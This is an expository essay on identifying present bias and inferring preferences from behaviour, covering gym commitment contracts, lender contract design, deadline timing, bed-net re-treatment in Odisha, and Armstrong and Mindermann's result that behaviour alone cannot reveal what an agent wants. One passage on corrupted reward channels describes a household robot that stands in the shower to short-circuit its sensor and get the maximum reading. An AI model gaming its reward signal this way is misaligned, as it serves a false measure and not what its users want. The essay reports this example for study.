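Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, give a further reason to doubt that signing a commitment contract shows self-knowledge. They offered 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest a choice between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they went at least 12 times in the next four weeks. About 49% chose the conditional offer, which makes sense only for someone who wants a push to exercise or is sure to go that often anyway.

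The researchers also offered $80 on condition that the member went fewer than 12 times. For this offer and similar ones for 8 and 16 visits, between 27% and 34% of members chose to limit their visits. In a later version of the paper, Carrera and colleagues report that about half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. It is hard to see how one person could need both. The researchers think many members misjudged what the offers were worth, and others may have felt they ought to accept.

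The researchers measured how much members wanted to change by asking them to predict their visits at various payments per visit and to say how much each payment scheme was worth to them. Someone who expects to go eight times should value an extra $1 a visit at about $8. If she values it at more, she presumably wants the payments to get her to the gym. By this measure, members on average wanted to go more often, but those who wanted it most were no more likely to accept the contracts. When the researchers told some members that people at this gym tend to overestimate their visits, fewer of them accepted contracts to go more often, which fits John's model.

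Carrera and colleagues estimate that members had an average β of 0.55 but expected it to be 0.84. They calculate that the contracts to go at least 8, 12 and 16 times left those who accepted them worse off by about $8, $19 and $11 each. Some members missed the target and lost the $80. Others put off their visits and then crammed in too many at the end. These estimates depend on the researchers' model of present bias and leave out the benefit to whoever receives the forfeited money. But members randomly assigned the 12-visit condition did go 3.5 more times than they otherwise would have.

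### How lenders profit from slight naivety

Gyms, like Bar-Gill's lenders, can design contracts around their customers' biases. DellaVigna and Malmendier surveyed 97 gyms around Boston and found that 87 offered a monthly contract that renewed automatically. In *Exploiting Naivete About Self-Control in the Credit Market*, Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010) explain why lenders would combine cheap basic terms with large penalties for delay.

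In the model, a borrower signs before she spends the money, so when she signs she weighs the spending and all the repayments equally. Once the first repayment is due, present bias tempts her to delay. Hardship rises more than proportionally with the size of a repayment. Suppose repaying x dollars at one time causes her x²/200 units of hardship, so $100 causes 50 units and $200 causes 200. Her present-bias parameter β is ½, and competition forces lenders to break even.

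If she predicts her behaviour correctly, her best loan is $200, with two compulsory repayments of $100. The money is worth 200 to her and each repayment causes her a hardship of 50, so she gains 100.

A lender can offer a naive borrower a contract that looks better. She gets $300 and can settle the debt with a single early payment of $174. If she pays only $100 on that date, she must pay $200 later. She plans to make the single payment, which would cause her about 151 in hardship and leave her with a gain of 149. But when the date comes, she gives later hardship only half weight, so paying $100 now and $200 later feels like 50 plus half of 200, or 150, which is slightly less than 151. She therefore delays, and her total hardship is 250, which leaves a gain of only 50.

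Even a slightly naive borrower makes this mistake. If she expects her β to be 0.51 instead of ½, she thinks delaying will feel like 152, so she still expects to pay the $174. She therefore takes the same loan as someone who expects no present bias, and loses half of what she could have gained. This small error is enough because the lender only has to make the early payment slightly less attractive than delay.

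The lender makes no profit on either loan. The borrower loses because she borrows too much and leaves too much of the repayment until later. A time-consistent borrower would pay the $174 and owe nothing more, so this loan would be a bargain for her. The lender would lose $126 on her and would have to offer worse terms if many borrowers were time-consistent.

Heidhues and Kőszegi show that banning large penalties for delaying small amounts can make borrowers better off. In the example, delaying $74 costs an extra $126. If the charge had to rise in proportion to the amount delayed, a slightly naive borrower would delay only slightly more than she planned and would lose little.

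### What a loss leaves unexplained

Most of these calculations compare what a customer paid with what the same behaviour would have cost under another contract, but a different contract might have changed the behaviour. Suppose Paul and Vera each pay $75 for a month at the gym and go four times, and each visit is worth $25 to them after allowing for the effort. With a pass at $10 a visit, Paul would still have gone four times, so the membership cost him $35 more than the pass would have. Vera would have gone only once, because paying each time would have put her off. The membership left her $25 better off than staying at home, while the pass would have left her only $15 better off. The gym's records for the two are identical, so a researcher who assumes that visits stay the same will report a loss of $35 for both.

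Paul's loss is real, but the records do not show what caused it. He may have overestimated his willpower or his free time, or a salesperson may have talked him into the contract. DellaVigna and Malmendier's evidence about late cancellations makes it unlikely that most members were like Vera, but they acknowledge that it cannot distinguish naivety about self-control from a general tendency to overestimate how much one will get done. The same two-month delay fits both a naive member with a β of 0.7 and a member with a β of 1 who keeps expecting next week to be less busy.

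## Why delay does not prove procrastination

A person who leaves a task until the last day may be procrastinating, or may have been waiting for a day when the task is easier. Someone with a month to file a form is right to skip a day when her child is ill if the next day is likely to be quieter. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open the option value of waiting. This value shrinks as the deadline approaches because fewer days remain on which the task might be easier. So even a time-consistent person becomes more likely to act near the deadline.

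Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, prove that a researcher cannot use records of when people finish a task to identify who is present-biased without assuming something about how the task's costs and benefits vary from day to day.

### Two people with the same deadline

Suppose Ana and Ben can each claim a refund by filing a form on Saturday or Sunday. The refund is worth 10 and arrives next month, whichever day they file. The effort of filing varies, and they learn each day's effort only that morning. Neither discounts the future, apart from any present bias.

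Ana has a β of ½ and knows it. Her cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. On Sunday the refund feels like 5, so she files if the cost is below 5, which has a 50% chance. When she files, the cost averages 2.5 and she gains 7.5, so reaching Sunday with the form unfiled is worth 3.75 to her on average. On Saturday that future value feels like 1.875, while filing at once feels like 5 minus the cost, so she files only if the cost is below 3.125, which has a 31.25% chance.

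Ben is time-consistent. His cost has a 31.25% chance of being 2, an 18.75% chance of being 8, and a 50% chance of being 12. On Sunday he files if the cost is below 10, so he has a 50% chance of filing. He gains 8 or 2 if the cost is 2 or 8 respectively, so reaching Sunday is worth 2.875 to him on average. On Saturday he files only if he would gain more than that, which requires a cost below 7.125. He therefore files on Saturday only if the cost is 2, which has a 31.25% chance.

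If the tax office watched a million people like Ana and a million like Ben, it would record the same rates for both groups. But it would need to know which kind of person it was dealing with before it changed the rules. Suppose it forces anyone who reaches Sunday to file. Ana's average cost is 5, so her expected long-run payoff from Sunday rises from 3.75 to 5. Ben's falls from 2.875 to 1.875, because half the time he has to bear a cost of 12 for a refund worth 10.

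Announcing the rule in advance would still help Ana and hurt Ben. Ana would feel less need to file on Saturday because she would have to file on Sunday anyway, so her Saturday rate would fall to 25%. Ben would file on Saturday at a cost of 8 as well as 2, to avoid the risk of having to file on Sunday at a cost of 12, so his rate would rise to 50%. The office would then be able to tell them apart, but only by imposing the rule on both.

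A third person, Cara, has the same β as Ana but doesn't foresee its effect on her later choice. Her costs are 2, 4 and 7, with the same probabilities as Ben's three costs. On Saturday she believes she would file on Sunday whatever the cost, since even 7 is less than the refund of 10. She expects to gain 5.125 by waiting, which feels like about 2.56, so she files on Saturday only if the cost is 2. But on Sunday the refund feels like 5, so she does not file if the cost is 7.

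| Person | β | Files on Saturday if the cost is below | Files on Sunday if the cost is below | Payoff from Sunday | Payoff if forced to file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | ½, foreseen | 3.125 | 5 | 3.75 | 5 |
| Ben | 1 | 7.125 | 10 | 2.875 | 1.875 |
| Cara | ½, not foreseen | 2.44 | 5 | 3.625 | 5.125 |

All three file at the same rates. Even if the office learned Cara's β, it would not know whether to force her. If her highest cost were 12 instead of 7, she would still file at the same rates, but forcing her would lower her payoff from 3.625 to 2.625.

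### The general result

Heidhues and Strack make assumptions that favour the researcher, who knows the exact probability that a person finishes in each period if she has not finished already. The person follows the β and δ model of present bias. Her payoff from finishing in each period is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, which she knows and the researcher does not. Without the restriction to independent draws from a fixed distribution, the question would be trivial. A researcher could explain any behaviour by supposing that the task took no effort on some days and a lot on others, with the chance of an effortless day in each period equal to the observed probability of finishing.

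They first prove that anyone who fits this description becomes more likely to finish as the deadline approaches, or at least no less likely, whatever her β and however well she foresees it.

The second result is the converse of the first. If a series of finishing probabilities never falls, and each one is above 0 and below 1, a person with any β and δ up to 1 could have produced it, whatever the penalty for missing the deadline. For each combination of β, δ and penalty, some distribution of payoffs would lead that person to finish with exactly those probabilities. Heidhues and Strack prove this for people who are fully sophisticated or fully naive, but not for those in between. For naive people, the proof also requires δ below 1 and a penalty greater than zero.

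The proof works because a person's decision to act today depends on both her β and the value of waiting, which depends on what tomorrow's costs might be. A change in the distribution of costs can therefore offset a change in β. For a sophisticated person, Heidhues and Strack build the distribution by placing possible payoffs exactly where she would be indifferent between acting and waiting in each period, then solving a set of linear equations.

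A falling rate would contradict the model for a single person, but not for a group. If half of a group files on the first of three days and the other half always waits for the third, the daily filing rates among those who have not yet filed are 50%, 0% and 100%.

Researchers often estimate β by assuming a particular shape for the cost distribution. Suppose the tax office assumes that everybody's costs are spread evenly from 0 to 10. It sees that Ana files half the time on Sunday, infers that her threshold is 5, and correctly concludes that she counts the refund at half its value. It mistakenly reaches the same conclusion about Ben, because the assumption fits both his Saturday and Sunday rates exactly even though it is false for him.

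Heidhues and Strack show how large such errors can be by simulating a person who has five periods to finish a task. She is time-consistent, and her payoffs are spread evenly over a range. The researcher knows δ and the mean and spread of her payoffs, but assumes the wrong shape for their distribution. Four standard shapes give estimates of β between 0.56 and 0.82. The normal distribution fits best of the four under the usual statistical criterion, so a careful researcher would report that she is naive with a β of about 0.82. It fits so closely that the researcher could not detect the mistake with a realistic amount of data.

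In another example from Heidhues and Strack, two people have 30 days to pay a parking fine. One is time-consistent and the other has a β of 0.8. Their costs follow the same general shape with different parameters. Each has about a 73% chance of paying on the last day if the fine is still unpaid, and their chances of paying differ by less than half a percentage point on every day. This is a problem for studies that treat lateness itself as a sign of bias. Heidhues and Strack mention one that classed people as procrastinators if they chose their health plan close to the deadline.

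Asking people whether they want an earlier deadline does not identify the present-biased ones in this setting. Nobody wants one, not even a sophisticated person, because an extra day is always another chance that the task will be easier to do. It is more useful to ask what people would pay to be rid of the task, for example by having someone else do their taxes at once. The value of waiting should drop quickly as the days run out if a person is waiting for a better day, and more slowly if she is just impatient. Even with this information, five periods of data on the simulated person are consistent with any β from 0.82 to 1.28. Twenty periods nearly determine β, provided the researcher already knows δ.

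None of this shows that procrastination is rare. Heidhues and Strack stress that present bias may still be a major reason people finish at the last minute.

### Changing one's mind

A preference reversal might be a more direct sign of present bias. It occurs when a person's choice between two rewards flips as both move further away in time. In an example from the economist Richard Thaler, people who prefer one apple today to two tomorrow tend to prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. Present bias can explain this because β lowers the value of tomorrow's apples relative to today's but applies equally to both distant dates.

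Researchers also look for reversals over time by asking people to make a plan and then letting them revise it. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, about 50% of people chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only about 20% did when they were unexpectedly allowed to choose again at the time of eating. Economists often cite this as an example of time inconsistency.

*Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) shows that time-consistent people could produce the same figures. Suppose that on any given day a person has a 20% chance of having eaten too much, in which case the healthy snack is better for her by 5. Otherwise the unhealthy snack is better by 1. If she doesn't know a week ahead how she will feel, she should order the healthy snack, since a 20% chance of gaining 5 outweighs an 80% chance of losing 1. Suppose also that 38% of people don't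 know how they will feel and the other 62% do. All of the first group and a fifth of the second order the healthy snack, about 50% of people in total. On the day, only the 20% who have eaten too much want it. About 30% of people switch to the unhealthy snack and nobody switches the other way, so the changes look like a systematic loss of willpower.

Strack and Taubinsky prove that this is hard to avoid. Their main theorem covers any choice between two options. It also covers options that lie along a line, such as how much of a job to do today, when people like an option less the further it is from their favourite. In these cases, if researchers know how a person ranks all the options in advance, they can rule out time consistency only if she ranks one option above another in advance and then reverses that ranking in every circumstance that might arise. For the snacks, she would have to plan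 to eat the healthy one and then want the unhealthy one every time. Strack and Taubinsky know of no experiment on revised plans that has found such a pattern.

Estimates of β from revised plans therefore depend heavily on assumptions about what people learn before they revise. Suppose workers plan to split a job equally between two dates, but do only 45% of it on average when the first date arrives. The usual method gives a β of 0.82 or 0.67, depending on how quickly work becomes more unpleasant as the amount increases. It assumes that the workers learn how hard the job will be on both dates at the moment they revise, and that the two difficulties are unrelated. Under other assumptions about what they learn and how the two dates are linked, the same figures fit a β anywhere from 0.15 to 8.17. A β above 1 would mean that the workers care too much about the future.

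Researchers could avoid the problem by assuming that people learn nothing important between making a plan and revising it. But then people who give in once should also give in the next time. In one food experiment, the correlation between a person's switches to less healthy food on two occasions was only 0.2 to 0.33, so stable differences between people explained 4% to 11% of the variation.

Strack and Taubinsky suggest measuring how strongly people prefer an option, in money they will receive or give up later. Suppose that a week ahead, a woman would give up $1 to have the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, she would give up $5 for the healthy snack 20% of the time and $1 for the unhealthy one 80% of the time. On average, the healthy snack is then worth only 20 cents more to her, so her valuations are inconsistent. This test assumes that money is worth the same to her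 however hungry she is, which seems reasonable for small sums.

Even so, it doesn't isolate present bias. Strack and Taubinsky count a person as time-consistent only if she also judges the odds correctly. If she thought she had a one in three chance of having eaten too much, instead of one in five, she would value the healthy snack at exactly $1 in advance even without present bias.

### Exclusion restrictions

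Another way to identify β is to find something that changes what the future is worth to a person without changing what she gets now, such as a loyalty card that earns her a free coffee after ten purchases. A stamp on the card does not make today's coffee taste better, so a customer who buys more often when she is close to the free one shows how much weight she gives to later rewards. Economists call the assumption that the stamp has no effect on today's enjoyment an exclusion restriction.

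In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020) prove that some such assumption is necessary in a common type of economic model, because for any β and δ, some set of payoffs explains a person's choices perfectly. They then show how two exclusion restrictions can usually narrow the possibilities to a few pairs of β and δ, or to just one.

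The simplest case has three periods. In the second period, the researcher compares two situations that offer the same immediate payoff but different prospects for the third. The difference in behaviour shows how much weight the person gives to the next period, which is β times δ. To separate the two factors, the researcher makes a similar comparison in the first period. The second and third periods are then both in the future, so β applies to both and only δ affects how the person trades one off against the other. A sophisticated person also takes into account that she will disagree with this trade-off in the second period.

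This result requires people to be sophisticated and to have correct expectations about how their circumstances will change. The researcher must also know the distribution of the random influences on their choices, which Heidhues and Strack do not assume. Even then, the estimates may be imprecise. Most of the behaviour depends on the product of β and δ, which is the same whether β is 0.8 and δ is 0.9 or the reverse. Abbring and colleagues find that a realistic amount of data can pin down this product well but leave each factor uncertain. They suggest that researchers look instead at people's willingness to restrict their own future choices, which is closer to what makes present bias distinctive.

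### Bed nets in Odisha

*Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models* (Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi, 2025) applies exclusion restrictions to households in rural Odisha, an Indian state where malaria is common. In 2007 a microlender, an organisation that makes small loans, offered its clients insecticide-treated bed nets on credit. The nets needed re-treating with insecticide every six months. Households could buy a net alone for 173 rupees and pay 15 for each re-treatment when it was due, or pay 203 for a net with two re-treatments included.

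About half of the 566 households bought a net, and the buyers were split almost equally between a contract with prepaid re-treatment and one that required payment on the spot. After six months, households had re-treated 92% of the nets with prepaid treatment and 36% of the others. After a year, the figures were 84% and 19%. The gap may reflect present bias, since paying on the spot means giving up money now for protection later. But the households that prepaid may also have been those most determined to keep their nets treated.

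To separate such explanations, the researchers asked people how likely they thought they were to catch malaria with no net, an untreated net and a treated net. People answered by holding up between zero and ten fingers. Mahajan and colleagues assume that these beliefs affect what a net is worth in the future but do not affect well-being today. This assumption would be false if, for example, people who think they are likely to catch malaria also suffer now from worrying about it.

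The researchers also asked people to choose between earlier and later payments, and a quarter of the people showed at least one preference reversal of the kind that present bias predicts. Mahajan and colleagues treat a reversal as an imperfect sign of a person's type, since some people may have misunderstood the questions. They assume that reversals are related to the decision to buy or re-treat a net only through the person's type. Like Abbring and colleagues, they assume a known distribution for the random influences on choice. These assumptions do not fully identify β and δ for naive people, so they also assume that everyone has the same δ.

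On these assumptions, they estimate that 36% of households were time-consistent and the rest time-inconsistent, with 48% naive and 16% sophisticated. The estimated β was 0.06 for naive households and 0.16 for sophisticated ones, both far below the average of 0.55 that Carrera and colleagues estimated for their gym members. With a β of 0.06, a household would value a benefit of 100 rupees in six months at only 6 rupees today. Mahajan and colleagues calculate that present bias, by reducing the use of nets, raised the typical household's expected malaria costs by about four times the price of a net.

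The estimates depend heavily on the assumptions. Assuming that every household is time-consistent gives a δ of 0.01, which implies an absurd degree of ordinary impatience. Assuming instead that reversals and contract choices reveal each household's type exactly gives a δ of 0.08 and a β of almost 1. Mahajan and colleagues ran simulations that support their three-type model over the model with only time-consistent households. But reversals were barely related to type, since the estimated share of time-consistent households is 35% among people who showed a reversal and 36% among the rest. The division into types therefore probably depends a good deal on the mathematical form of the model.

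Households' choice of contract did not reveal their type either. The estimates suggest that naive households were more likely than sophisticated ones to buy the prepaid re-treatments, even though sophisticated households should have valued them as a way to bind themselves.

### People who predict their behaviour but misread its cause

Researchers often test whether people understand their own present bias by asking them to predict what they will do. They count anyone who predicts correctly as sophisticated. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2025) argue in *Misinterpreting Yourself* that a person can pass this test while remaining naive, which they call apparent sophistication.

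In their model, a person remembers what he did but not exactly why. He underestimates his present bias and never corrects the estimate. When he gives in more often than he expected, he concludes that he enjoys the activity more than he thought.

Suppose Leo goes to a party each week. His enjoyment starts at a rate of 10 an hour and falls by 1 with each hour he stays. Each hour also does him 5 worth of harm later, through lost sleep and missed work, so in the long run he would do best to stay for 5 hours. His β is 0.6, which makes the later harm feel like 3, so he stays for 7. But he thinks his β is 0.8, which would make the harm feel like 4, so he had expected to stay for 6.

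Leo explains the extra hour by deciding that parties are more fun than he thought. This makes him stay even longer, and he then has to explain that too. Suppose he judges each party half by his general opinion of parties and half by how this one looks. His opinion settles when he believes that the first moments of a party are worth 12 an hour. He then predicts that he will stay for 8 hours, which is 12 minus 4. An average party looks like a 10 to him, so he values it at 11, the average of 12 and 10. He subtracts 3 and does stay for 8 hours.

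Leo's prediction is now perfect, but he is further from what he wanted than when he started. If he had known his true β, he would have stayed for 7 hours. A researcher who assumes that Leo knows how much he enjoys parties will also misjudge him. Before the party, Leo would pay at a rate of 1 an hour to leave slightly earlier, because he thinks the last moments of his stay are worth 4 an hour and will cost him 5 an hour later. The researcher infers that Leo ignores a fifth of the later cost, and therefore that he is sophisticated with a β of 0.8. In fact, those last moments are worth only 2 an hour to him, so he would gain 3 an hour by leaving slightly earlier.

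Heidhues and colleagues think that something like this happens with payday loans, small and expensive loans that borrowers often renew instead of repaying. In a study by Allcott and colleagues, inexperienced borrowers had an estimated β of 0.73 but expected it to be 0.92. For experienced borrowers, both figures were 0.86. The measured β thus rose towards what borrowers believed, as it would for Leo. If they had learned the truth about themselves, their expectations should have fallen to 0.73. The match is not exact, since both figures should end at 0.92 under the model. Allcott and colleagues suggest instead that borrowers understood their bias all along and learned only how hard the loans were to repay.

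A change in incentives can help distinguish the two accounts. If the later cost of each hour rose from 5 to 6, Leo would expect to cut his stay by 48 minutes but would cut it by only 36, because he would still overestimate the weight he gives to the future. The experienced payday borrowers likewise overestimated how much they would reduce their borrowing in return for a payment.

Leo's predictions should also fail when he moves to a new city, where he has no record of past parties. At first he would again expect to stay for 6 hours and end up staying for 7. Heidhues and colleagues think this could explain why people in some studies quickly learn to predict their own behavior in one familiar setting, while adults with decades of experience of their own behavior still make naive predictions in new settings.

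## Why any behaviour fits any preferences

The tax office that watched Ana and Ben knew what kind of bias to look for, but could not detect it because it did not know their costs. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that an observer who assumes nothing about the mistakes people make can learn nothing about what they want, even if the observer knows what a person would do in every possible situation. They also argue that it does not help to choose the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several theories fit the same facts.

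### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R represents what she wants by assigning a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. The planner p turns any reward function into a policy, which lists what she would do in each situation. The planner contains all of her reasoning, including her foresight, her forgetfulness and her present bias. A pair is compatible with her behaviour when p(R) = π, where π is her policy.

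Suppose Iris has a free hour every afternoon and another at bedtime, and can spend each reading a book or scrolling on her phone. She always reads in the afternoon and scrolls at bedtime, so her policy is (book, phone). Leaving ties aside, she could have any of four combinations of preferences for the two times. Each fits her behaviour if she has a suitable planner.

| Prefers in the afternoon | Prefers at bedtime | When she chooses wrongly | How to help her |
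|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Phone | Never | Leave her alone |
| Book | Book | At bedtime | Hide the phone at bedtime |
| Phone | Phone | In the afternoon | Hide the book in the afternoon |
| Phone | Book | Always | Hide the book in the afternoon and the phone at bedtime |

Iris does the same things in all four rows. Most people would still guess that one of the first two is right, and hardly anyone would pick the last.

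The general proof takes one line, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it trivial. For any policy π and reward function R, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Then p(R) = π. This planner ignores what the person wants, which may seem like cheating, but the planners in the table take it into account. In the second row, for example, in the afternoon Iris takes the option she prefers and at bedtime she takes the other one, so her behaviour would change if her preferences did.

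The observer can learn a little about the planner from behaviour. For instance, Iris cannot have a planner that always returns (phone, phone). But any planner that can produce her policy does so for at least one reward function, so the observer can rule out some planners but no reward functions.

Watching Iris in well-chosen environments would not help, because she could make new errors in each one. Amin and Singh suggested this method for agents who always act optimally.

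Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without some further assumption. The same problem arises when an observer reasons with probabilities. To work out how likely Iris's behaviour would be if she had a certain reward function, the observer has to average over all the planners she might have, weighting each by how likely it is, and can't get those weights from her behaviour.

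### How badly a helper could do

A helper's regret is the reward a person loses because the helper did not know what she wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann take their result about regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies machines that receive false reward signals. In one of its examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. If the robot has no idea which readings are false, it cannot do better by baking cakes instead, because the reading for cakes might be the false one.

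Their theorem is that if we assume nothing about how the signal goes wrong, every strategy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible strategy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to a machine that watches a person instead of a signal, and Iris's case shows why it holds. Suppose a machine chooses how she spends her two free hours, each worth between 0 and 1 to her. The largest possible regret is 2, which occurs if the machine twice chooses something worth 0 over something worth 1.

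Now suppose Iris might value books at 1 and her phone at 0, or the other way round. Each hour's choice is worth 1 in one case and 0 in the other. So if the machine's choices are worth x in total to an Iris who likes books, they are worth 2 − x to an Iris who likes her phone. Either could have had 2, so the regrets are 2 − x and x. These add up to 2, so at least one is 1 or more. The machine can keep its expected regret to 1 by tossing a coin each hour. If it makes definite choices, some reward function that fits Iris's behaviour gives it a regret of 2.

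In the published reviews of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper for NeurIPS 2018, a machine learning conference, one reviewer complained that the submitted version presented this theorem as new. The complaint does not affect whether the theorem is true, but it was fair, and the final paper credits Everitt and colleagues.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem concerns the worst case. A helper who thinks there is only a one in a million chance that Iris dislikes everything she does can mostly ignore that possibility and expect to do much better than a coin flip. The helper's estimate may well be sensible, but it is not based on watching Iris.

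### Simple explanations that are no use

Many explanations fit any set of facts, and people usually choose among them by preferring simple ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. This rule does not eliminate all the stranger explanations of Iris's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They describe three pairs that are about as simple as any compatible pair can be, but are useless as guides to what a person wants.

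| Pair | Reward for what Iris does | Reward for the alternative | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Returns (book, phone) for any rewards |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Double negative | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

A helper who accepted the indifferent pair would think nothing could make Iris better or worse off. The greedy pair implies she always does what is best for her, so a helper who accepted it would never correct a mistake. The double negative implies she would be better off doing the opposite of everything she does, as with Rubinstein and Salant's unhappy chooser.

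To see why these pairs are so simple, suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything a person would do is a million bits long. Any compatible pair also reproduces her behaviour once a short instruction is added to apply the planner to the reward function, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than a million bits. A programmer can turn the million-bit program into any of the three pairs by adding a few lines. For the greedy pair, these lines give a reward of 1 to whatever action the program picks and 0 to any other. If the extra lines take 100 bits, these pairs are at most slightly more than 100 bits longer than the simplest compatible pair.

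Armstrong said in a short talk that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational". Under that explanation, every decision in a person's life was the best she could have made.

Simplicity also does little to separate the right explanation from its opposite. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of every reward and then does what p would do. If −p receives the reward function −R, the two reversals cancel and it returns p(R), the same policy that p returns for R. Suppose Iris really prefers reading at both times but gives in to her phone at bedtime, as in the second row of the first table. Reversing both signs gives the third row, in which she prefers scrolling at both times and acts against that preference in the afternoon. Two minus signs turn either explanation into the other, so neither can be much more complex.

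In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) consider whether it would help to assume that a person uses the same planner for many similar tasks. This assumption rules out planners that behave arbitrarily from one task to the next, but it still allows the opposite reward function, −R, because someone who maximises R in every task also minimises −R in every task.

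Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. One could count a program's running time as well as its length. The greedy pair is slow if its planner runs the whole program for Iris's behaviour once per action to find out which action earns the reward. But if the planner can read the reward function's code, a programmer can add a shortcut that runs the program for her behaviour only once. The indifferent pair needs no shortcut. One could also require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That excludes all three pairs, but it allows a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

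### A mistake and a taste that lead to the same bids

People offer more for a product if they have just heard a high number, even when the number has nothing to do with the product. In an experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it is one of the least disputed biases. Yet Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste.

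Suppose Hugo and Elsa bid at different auctions for chocolates worth €20 to each of them. The auctioneer reads out a random number before the bidding starts, and both bid €25 after a high number and €15 after a low one. Hugo does this by mistake, because the number distorts his idea of what the chocolates are worth. Elsa knows exactly what they are worth, but she enjoys naming a number close to one she has just heard, enough to risk paying €5 too much or missing out on the chocolates. Hugo has an ordinary reward function and a biased planner, while Elsa has an unusual reward function and a rational planner. If the auctioneer stopped reading out numbers, Hugo would be better off, but Elsa would lose something she enjoys.

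A further experiment would not necessarily tell them apart. If the auctioneer offered to skip the number for €1, Hugo might accept, but someone with Elsa's taste would also accept if she enjoyed paying to have numbers skipped. Most people would reject this explanation as silly because they already have a good idea of what people enjoy, which is what the observer is trying to find out.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than her behaviour does. Suppose 20 things influence a woman's bids, and each could be a mistake or a taste. The same bids then have just over a million possible explanations. To pick one, an observer needs the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, or 20 bits of information, and the bids contain none of them.

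### Whether the right explanation is also simple

The argument so far shows that some useless explanations are nearly as simple as possible, but not that they are simpler than the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture informally that they are. They call a pair "reasonable" if it agrees with human judgements about what is rational. They do not define this more exactly, because an exact definition would nearly solve the whole problem.

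Some readers have objected that the right explanation might be the simplest. Suppose that the shortest way to reproduce a woman's behaviour is to work out what she wants and then apply her biases. The right pair would then take about a million bits, and the useless pairs would take those bits plus 100 more for their extra lines. Each extra bit halves an explanation's probability under the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, so Occam's razor would overwhelmingly favour the right pair. If the right pair instead takes 1,010,000 bits, Occam's razor would favour the useless pairs just as strongly.

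Armstrong and Mindermann give three reasons to expect the second case. One is that biases are intricate. Anchoring seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, for example, and a reasonable pair has to account for such differences in every situation. The greedy and indifferent pairs imply that the person never loses anything by her choices, which takes almost no space to record. But her behaviour is intricate too, and the program that reproduces it must already give different bids for chocolate and wine. The question is how much longer it would have to be to separate the part of each bid that is a mistake.

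People also disagree about what is rational. In one study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Whether a pair of preferences and biases is reasonable therefore depends partly on who is judging, and we can't tell from a person's behaviour whose judgement to use. This is good evidence that several pairs are reasonable, but the simplest pair could still be one of them.

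People have tried for thousands of years to find a simple way to infer what someone wants from what she does, and their failure is some evidence that no simple way exists. But physicists have not finished finding the laws of nature either, and few people take that as a reason to give up on simplicity in physics.

The conjecture is plausible but unproved, and the objection still stands, though it is weaker in the case of the opposite reward function. Even if the right pair is the simplest, its opposite differs from it by only two minus signs, and which is shorter could depend on whether the programming language describes goals as rewards to maximise or costs to minimise. It would be alarming if such a convention determined whether a machine helped someone or worked against her.

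The choice of language is also a problem for the other results. The shortest program for something in one language may be much longer in another, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that in a sufficiently contrived language the right pair could be the single symbol 0. They therefore restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which a short program can build the three useless pairs or reverse the signs. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, since the greedy planner needs little more than a loop that compares rewards, but they do not specify how short the program must be. The right pair might also be quite short in a language designed with human ideas about wanting and regretting built in, but then the designer would have supplied the missing information.

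A NeurIPS reviewer criticised the submitted version for assuming, without justification, that the right pair is complex even for someone who already knows the behaviour. The reviewer also said that the results meant little if the extra lines of program were long. The reviewer found the reply to the first criticism convincing and raised the paper's score. The final version uses simpler proofs but still sets no limit on the length of the extra lines. Another reviewer objected that the paper makes strong claims about human behaviour without any experiment on humans. That objection still holds, and it matters for the conjecture, which is about real people, but hardly for the theorem about planners, which needs no data.

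Two explanations of Iris's behaviour give the same predictions, but a helper will do different things depending on which one they act on. Some readers think that the argument proves too much, because physicists also choose between theories that fit the same facts. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the paper, gives the example of tiny invisible angels who push every particle exactly as general relativity says it should move. No observation could favour either theory, but nobody needs to settle the matter, because an engineer can use either one. One reader of the post pointed out that the angels would matter to somebody who cared about angels. A helper is in a similar position, because the helper cares about what Iris wants.

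*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes a similar distinction using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating something as if it had beliefs and desires in order to predict it. Someone who wants to satisfy a person's preferences also treats her as having desires, but for a different purpose. The most convenient description for predicting her behaviour may be the wrong one to act on.

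### How people read one another

People judge what others want all the time and often agree, which is hard to explain if any behaviour fits any preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to humans as much as to machines, so people must share some assumptions that do not come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, because they are about what counts as a preference and what counts as an error.

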